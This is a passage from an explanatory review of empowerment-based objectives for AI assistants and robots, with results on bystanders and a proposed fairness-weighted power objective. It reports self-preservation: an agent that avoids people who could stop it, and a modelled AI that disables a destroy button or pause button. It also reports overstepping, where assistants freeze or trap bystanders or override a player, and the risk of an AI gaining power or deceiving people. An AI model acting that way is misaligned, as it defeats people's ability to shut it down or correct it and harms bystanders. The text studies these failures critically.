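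The controller does have an advantage over a fixed mix, because it finds the right proportion itself and adapts when conditions change. When the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through, its flaw rate was 6.1% for a target of 5%, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold. Four ways of choosing the default action gave flaw rates between 9.8% and 11.1% for a target of 10%.

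They also tested the method on text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tracks unethical choices. In one game, a target of 15% reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no clear loss of reward. In another, a target of 10% reduced them from 30% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward. These rates depend on language models' judgments of violations.

A gridworld experiment compared the method directly with attainable utility preservation. An agent crossed a grid where animals were common in summer and rare in winter, and it caused harm by entering an occupied cell. The agent caused harm in about the same share of steps with a fixed weight (22.5%) as with an adjustable one (22.9%), but it earned more reward with the adjustable weight (70 against 62). In a 70-step winter example, the adjustable weight let the agent visit 36 cells instead of 19, but the total harm was 55 instead of 19. When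 the world becomes safer, the controller lowers the weight until the agent causes harm at the permitted rate again.

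## Preserving and increasing the influence of people

The impact measures described so far protect people only indirectly, by limiting how a machine changes its surroundings or its own options. A more direct approach is to measure the influence of the people around the machine and have the machine preserve or increase it. The definition of empowerment stays the same, but the actions and sensors are now a person's.

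Preserving people's empowerment avoids some faults of penalizing the machine's own influence. A robot could lower its own empowerment by breaking a vase. But the owner can keep an intact vase or get rid of it, and loses that 1 bit of choice when it breaks, so a robot that preserves the owner's empowerment has a reason to leave the vase alone. A switch that cuts the power to a million homes gives its holder only 1 bit of empowerment, but if each household can choose whether to turn on its lights, a blackout takes away a million bits in total.

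### A replacement for Asimov's laws

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws: a robot may not injure a person or let one come to harm through inaction, it must obey orders, and it must protect itself. Earlier laws take priority over later ones. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) object that no robot can reliably apply a word like "harm", which even lawyers argue about. They suggest three channel capacities that capture some of the same intentions without using language.

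| Law | Replacement | Runs from | Runs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect people | Human empowerment | The person's actions | What the person senses |
| Obey | Transfer empowerment | The person's actions | What the robot senses |
| Protect yourself | Robot empowerment | The robot's actions | What the robot senses |

In one of their simulations, a laser barrier stops a person from passing, but the robot can safely block the beam with its body. Human empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam. If the laser cuts off half of the places the person could otherwise reach, blocking it adds 1 bit of empowerment. The robot has an incentive to do this only when the person is close enough to walk through within the few steps that the calculation covers. It also has an incentive not to stand right beside the person, where it would be in the way.

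Transfer empowerment gives the robot a reason to stay where the person can affect it and to respond reliably. If the person can move in four directions and the robot copies each move, the person's moves carry 2 bits about the robot's position, compared with none if the robot ignores the person. But a robot that always does the opposite also scores 2 bits. Salge and Polani argue that people could learn any consistent response and use it to give commands. The measure therefore rewards the robot for being controllable, which obedience requires, but not for doing what the person meant.

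The three quantities can conflict. In another simulation, the robot shuts down whenever a person comes too close, so at close range the person gains influence over the robot's position and the robot loses it. A robot that maximized only its own empowerment would keep away from anyone who could stop it. A computer-controlled companion in a video game behaved this way, avoiding places where the player could shoot it. It stopped doing so once it was programmed to assume that the player would never kill it.

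Asimov's strict ranking doesn't work for these measures because some action nearly always raises human empowerment slightly, so the other two measures would never affect the robot's choice. The game companion used a weighted sum of the three instead. It first saved itself, letting the player take minor damage, and then killed the enemies threatening them both. Salge and Polani suspect that human empowerment alone would be enough if the robot looked far enough ahead, because a broken or unresponsive robot can't help anyone later. Their simulations didn't test this, since the companion looked only a few steps ahead.

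### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant usually has to guess what a person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, avoid this by adding the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward:

$$r(s) = r_{\text{original}}(s) + c\, \mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}(s)$$

The first term covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. If heavy objects block a hallway, the assistant would clear a path and let the person walk, instead of carrying them to where it thinks they want to go.

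The test used a grid where a simulated person wanted to reach a certain cell but was trapped by blocks that only the assistant could move. The table gives results from 100 trials with the person trapped in the centre. The last column counts only successful trials.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
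| Considers every cell a possible goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximizes the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Guessing the person's goal failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so nothing changed. Maximizing empowerment avoided this problem but took nearly twice as many steps as guessing correctly.

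Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult game where the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but didn't know where the flags were. Calculating empowerment was too slow, so the researchers simulated 10 random flights from each state and used the variance of the final positions as a bonus instead. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot trained with this bonus and 17% with one trained without it.

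The bonus had to be small, since with a larger weight the copilot overrode the player and hovered, presumably because a hovering lander can still go anywhere, unlike a landed one. The bonus also measured how controllable the lander was, not how much of that control belonged to the player, because the player and copilot steered the same craft. On a seven-point scale, players rated their own control at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The survey's clearest finding was that the copilot made parts of the task easier.

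### Effective empowerment as the assistant's reward

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues train an assistant to increase the person's effective empowerment, using the contrastive estimates described earlier. They also prove a link between this quantity and how well the person does. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the discounted sum of the person's effective empowerment, $\bar{V}$ the person's average total reward across possible goals, and $\beta$ a measure of how reliably the person picks better actions. Then, if the assistant looks far enough ahead,

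$$\bar{V} \ge \frac{e}{\beta} \sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

where $e$ is the constant 2.718. Quadrupling effective empowerment therefore doubles the reward that the theorem guarantees. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals cover all states evenly and that every state is reachable. It also guarantees only an average over goals, so an assistant could raise $\mathcal{E}$ and still make things worse for a person whose particular goal it had blocked.

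The method of Du and colleagues did well on grids with two blocks, but with five or more it did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The newer method did much better on these harder grids. The researchers then tested assistants in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook trained to imitate human players. The table shows the reward the cook earned together with each kind of assistant.

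| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Ring-shaped | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the cook put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, instead of filling a different pot that was nearly full.

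Effective empowerment has a drawback here, because it depends on what the person actually chooses. Someone who makes tea every morning has 0 bits of effective empowerment over their drink. If an assistant spoiled the tea enough that the person chose coffee half the time, they would have 1 bit. The maximum over all policies avoids this problem but is much harder to estimate.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

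Programmers who use AI assistants often accept a long suggestion and then must repair the part that rests on a wrong assumption. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* presents Empower, a method that trains an assistant to stop before making such assumptions. The method cuts human-written programs at random points and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the text after each cut is. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.

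Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The running product is 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.25, so the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer. The reasoning is that predictable typing carries little information about the future, so if the assistant does it, the programmer's next action is more likely to be a real choice.

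In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. The assistant made 38% fewer suggestions than the baseline, but the programmers accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. Programmers simulated by a language model also solved nearly three times as many hard coding problems, on average, with this assistant as with one trained by ordinary imitation.

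These results are good evidence for stopping at uncertain points. They are weaker evidence for empowerment as a goal, because the method never estimates how a suggestion affects what the programmer can do later. How predictable a piece of code is also doesn't show how much it matters. The assistant would stop at a variable name that is hard to predict, even if the name hardly matters. It would write a common but insecure default without asking, because the default is easy to predict, even though that choice matters a great deal.

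### When helping one person costs another

All these assistants serve one person and treat everyone else as part of the surroundings. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander, someone who shares the user's space but whom the assistant doesn't serve. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might book the few meeting rooms so often that other people can't plan their own work.

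Let $E_i(s; \pi)$ be person $i$'s effective empowerment in state $s$ when the assistant follows policy $\pi$. Yang and colleagues add this up over time, with later steps discounted, and define bystander disempowerment as the loss compared with a reference assistant:

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t E_i(S_t; \pi)\Big], \qquad D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference, which acts at random in the experiments. The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive.

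### The theorem on trade-offs

Their theorem concerns "trade-off actions", which raise the user's present and future empowerment by at least $\delta_U$ and lower the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$, compared with the reference. Let $\eta$ be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference does, added up over the discounted steps. Let $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ be the most that the bystander gains from everything else the assistant does differently. The theorem then states that

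$$\eta\, \delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}} \quad \Rightarrow \quad D_B > 0$$

A corollary is that if the assistant keeps closing a bottleneck that the bystander needs to pass through, each closure that helps the user is a trade-off action.

The theorem is nearly a tautology, because a bystander whose losses exceed their gains has a net loss by definition. It does show that the assistant can cause this loss without intending harm, and that the result depends on how often the assistant takes trade-off actions, not on whether the surroundings make them possible. It is a poor guide to the size of the loss. Suppose the assistant makes the bystander lose 0.1 bits at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$. The discounted total is 10 bits, but each action's $\delta_B$ already includes all the later losses, so $\delta_B$ is 10, $\eta$ is 100, and their product is 1,000 bits.

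### Four hundred grids

Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts of walls and movable boxes on a 5-by-5 grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal, got a point for reaching it, and received a new goal elsewhere. The weakest assistant could only push adjacent boxes, and the strongest could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. For each layout, they trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

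| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results for the weaker assistants but very different results for the stronger ones. Since the layouts were the same, the difference must come from what the assistants learned to do. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it. The other assistant calculates the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it already allows for these movements and gains less from stopping them. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

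The lower percentages are hard to interpret. Any positive $D_B$ counts as disempowerment, however small, so an assistant that raised or lowered the bystander's influence by chance would disempower the bystander in about half of the layouts. Only the 96% is far above half, and the 27% and 31% suggest that bystanders often gained influence. When the random assistant used as the reference has the power to freeze, it will sometimes use it, which makes the trained assistant look better by comparison.

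In the worst layouts, the assistants disempowered the bystander in four ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another used boxes to build a narrow gap and stood in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user never needed that corner. This assistant did no active harm, but its behaviour counts as disempowering because the random assistant would sometimes have moved the box and freed the bystander by accident. The fourth froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user.

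### What reachability misses

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation depend on which states or rewards remain available, while effective empowerment depends on whether the bystander's own actions determine which of them result. Suppose a bystander can choose between two rooms, which gives them 1 bit of influence. If an assistant starts carrying them to a room chosen by coin toss, both rooms are still reachable, but the bystander's choice no longer matters, so their influence falls to 0 bits. Similarly, freezing makes no state permanently unreachable, because it wears off after three steps.

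The experiments measured only part of what the definition covers. To estimate a person's influence, the program tried each possible first action, let everyone, including the assistant, move at random for the rest of the three steps, and recorded where the person ended up. This is close to causal action influence over the person's own position three steps later. It detects boxes in the way, but not an assistant that undoes whatever the person does, because the simulated assistant acts at random. The reported rates may therefore miss some of the disempowerment that the definition captures and reachability does not.

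### Adding the bystander's influence

An obvious remedy is for the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further layouts, where people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. Maximizing the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward also rose, but the user's fell significantly.

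Whether this trade is fair depends on who the assistant is meant to serve. A person who buys an assistant may not accept worse service for a stranger's benefit, though the same person would want protection from other people's assistants. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the right weights. The method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

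### Power as the ability to reach many goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) question whether channel capacity is the right measure of a person's power. They argue that it has no clear connection to getting what one wants, ignores people's mistakes and expectations, and provides no way to combine the power of several people. They draw on the capability approach, associated with the economist Amartya Sen, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do.

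A goal $g$ is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The person's ability to attain it from state $s$ is the discounted probability of getting there:

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the world ends in a state outside $g$, the value is 0. The expectation uses a model of how the person would act if they had that goal, including mistakes. The AI needs no belief about which goal the person really has. Adding up over all possible goals gives individual power:

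$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms. For example, a person's power in two unconnected situations should add up, which leads to the logarithm. They also require that two goals a person can attain for certain count for more than two coin tosses, which makes $\zeta$ greater than 1, and they suggest $\zeta = 2$. A person who can attain any one of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, the same as their empowerment.

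### How the two measures compare

Heitzig and Potham prove that for a single choice by a perfectly rational person, with each outcome as one goal and $\zeta = 1$, individual power is at least as large as empowerment. On the panel whose buttons work 90% of the time, the person can turn the lamp on or off, each with probability 0.9. Their power is $\log_2 1.8 = 0.85$ bits, compared with 0.53 bits of empowerment. With $\zeta = 2$, power is $\log_2 1.62 = 0.70$ bits, and the proof guarantees only that it is at least as large as a version of empowerment that subtracts the remaining uncertainty about the outcome, here $0.53 - 0.47 = 0.06$ bits.

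The relationship no longer holds when people make mistakes. Suppose the buttons always work but the person presses the wrong one 40% of the time. Empowerment is still 1 bit, because it assumes the best possible use of the buttons, but power with $\zeta = 1$ is only $\log_2 1.2 = 0.26$ bits. Power's sensitivity to mistakes is an advantage for an AI that is meant to help real people, since clearer labels on the buttons would raise the person's power but not their empowerment.

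Counting goals still doesn't account for how important each goal is. If reaching each patch of floor is a goal, someone who can walk to 61 identical patches still scores higher than the doctor who can save a patient or let them die. Heitzig and Potham recognize that the result depends on how finely the designer divides up goals. They suggest the sum could weight each goal by how likely people are to have it, but this brings back some of the guessing the method was meant to avoid.

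### Combining people, times and risks

The power of everyone at one moment is

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula favors equality. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 2 bits each give $P = 1$. If one has 4 bits and the other none, $P$ is −0.09, though the total is the same.

A corollary is that if $k$ is at most $2^{\xi} - 1$, taking away one person's last bit can't be justified by any gain to $k$ others who also have 1 bit. With $\xi = 1$, no gain to one other person can justify the loss, but gains to two others could outweigh it if each rose above 2 bits. Protecting one person against gains to eight billion others would require a $\xi$ of about 33.

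The AI's objective then combines all future moments and all the ways things might turn out:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ penalizes periods of low power and $\rho$ penalizes uncertainty. The AI usually chooses actions that lead to higher $L$, but not always the highest, because the measure or the AI's model of the world may be wrong.

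Oddly, adding a person with finite power always lowers $P$, because each such person adds a positive term to the sum in the formula. $P$ is 1 bit for two people with 2 bits of power each, and 0.42 bits for three. Heitzig and Potham keep the set of people fixed and mention population ethics as an open problem.

### What such an AI might do

Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the objective in experiments. They work out its consequences in small mathematical models, and it does better than empowerment in some of them. If a person sometimes makes mistakes, the AI should ask for confirmation. With a 10% chance of a mistake at each step and $\gamma_h = 0.99$, asking once raises the person's ability to get what they want from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly. The AI should also make binding commitments about its future behavior, because people can plan better when they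 know how it will respond. Less formally, Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to follow useful social norms and usually to divide resources equally.

The AI should also limit how many options it offers. Suppose a person with rationality $\beta_h$ chooses from a menu of $k$ items and is more likely to pick the wrong one as the menu grows. The best size is then about

$$k = \frac{e^{\beta_h} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

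For $\beta_h = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best menu has about six items, but the person then gets the one they want only 60% of the time, compared with 88% for a menu of two. For more careful people the best menu is longer, and their success rate with it falls towards one half. An AI that followed this rule would limit the choices it offers, but it might still offer far more than most people would like.

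More worryingly, in a model where a person can have a pause button and a destroy button, the AI usually keeps the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently remove the help it provides. It may also disable the pause button if it expects people to pause it often, or if they depend on it heavily. This is reasonable if the AI really is helping. But people would most need the destroy button if the AI's model were wrong, and the AI would then still calculate that they were better off without the button.

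Heitzig and Potham list other risks. The AI might gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them cooperate. They suggest adding penalties for such deception and call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

### Influence and welfare

People often give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can no longer travel as freely. An assistant that maximized the parents' empowerment would have a reason to discourage them from having the child, and so would one that maximized $P$, because the child is an additional person. Someone who gives a friend their car keys before drinking wants less influence for the evening, and an assistant that returned the keys would raise their short-term empowerment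 against their wishes.

Looking further ahead answers part of this objection. Salge and Polani point out that laws restrict people's freedom in the short term to prevent lasting damage, and that a drunk driver may lose all their options in a crash. But a longer horizon doesn't help with the child, whom the parents may want even if having one permanently reduces their options. The copilot that refused to land made the same kind of mistake, because landing ended the player's options but was also the purpose of the game.

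These cases suggest using a person's influence as a safeguard, not as the main goal. Du and colleagues found that inferring the goal works better when the assistant has a short, correct list of possible goals, and they propose combining the two approaches. Heitzig and Potham mention a rule that would let an AI pursue its user's aims only through actions that don't reduce people's total power in the long run. Such a rule would allow the family to have a child if the assistant gave enough weight to what the child would later be able to do.

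Any method for preserving or increasing the influence of more than one person has to weigh those people against each other, and choosing the weights is a political decision as well as a technical one. Myers and colleagues warn that designers should consider existing inequalities when they decide whom to empower. They add that reversing one sign in their method would produce an assistant that minimizes someone's influence, which could be used against political opponents.

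The only evidence from real people comes from the studies of 20 Lunar Lander players and 18 programmers, and neither study included a bystander. The results on conflicts between people come from simulated walkers on 25 cells that followed fixed plans and never adapted to the assistant, complained about it or switched it off.
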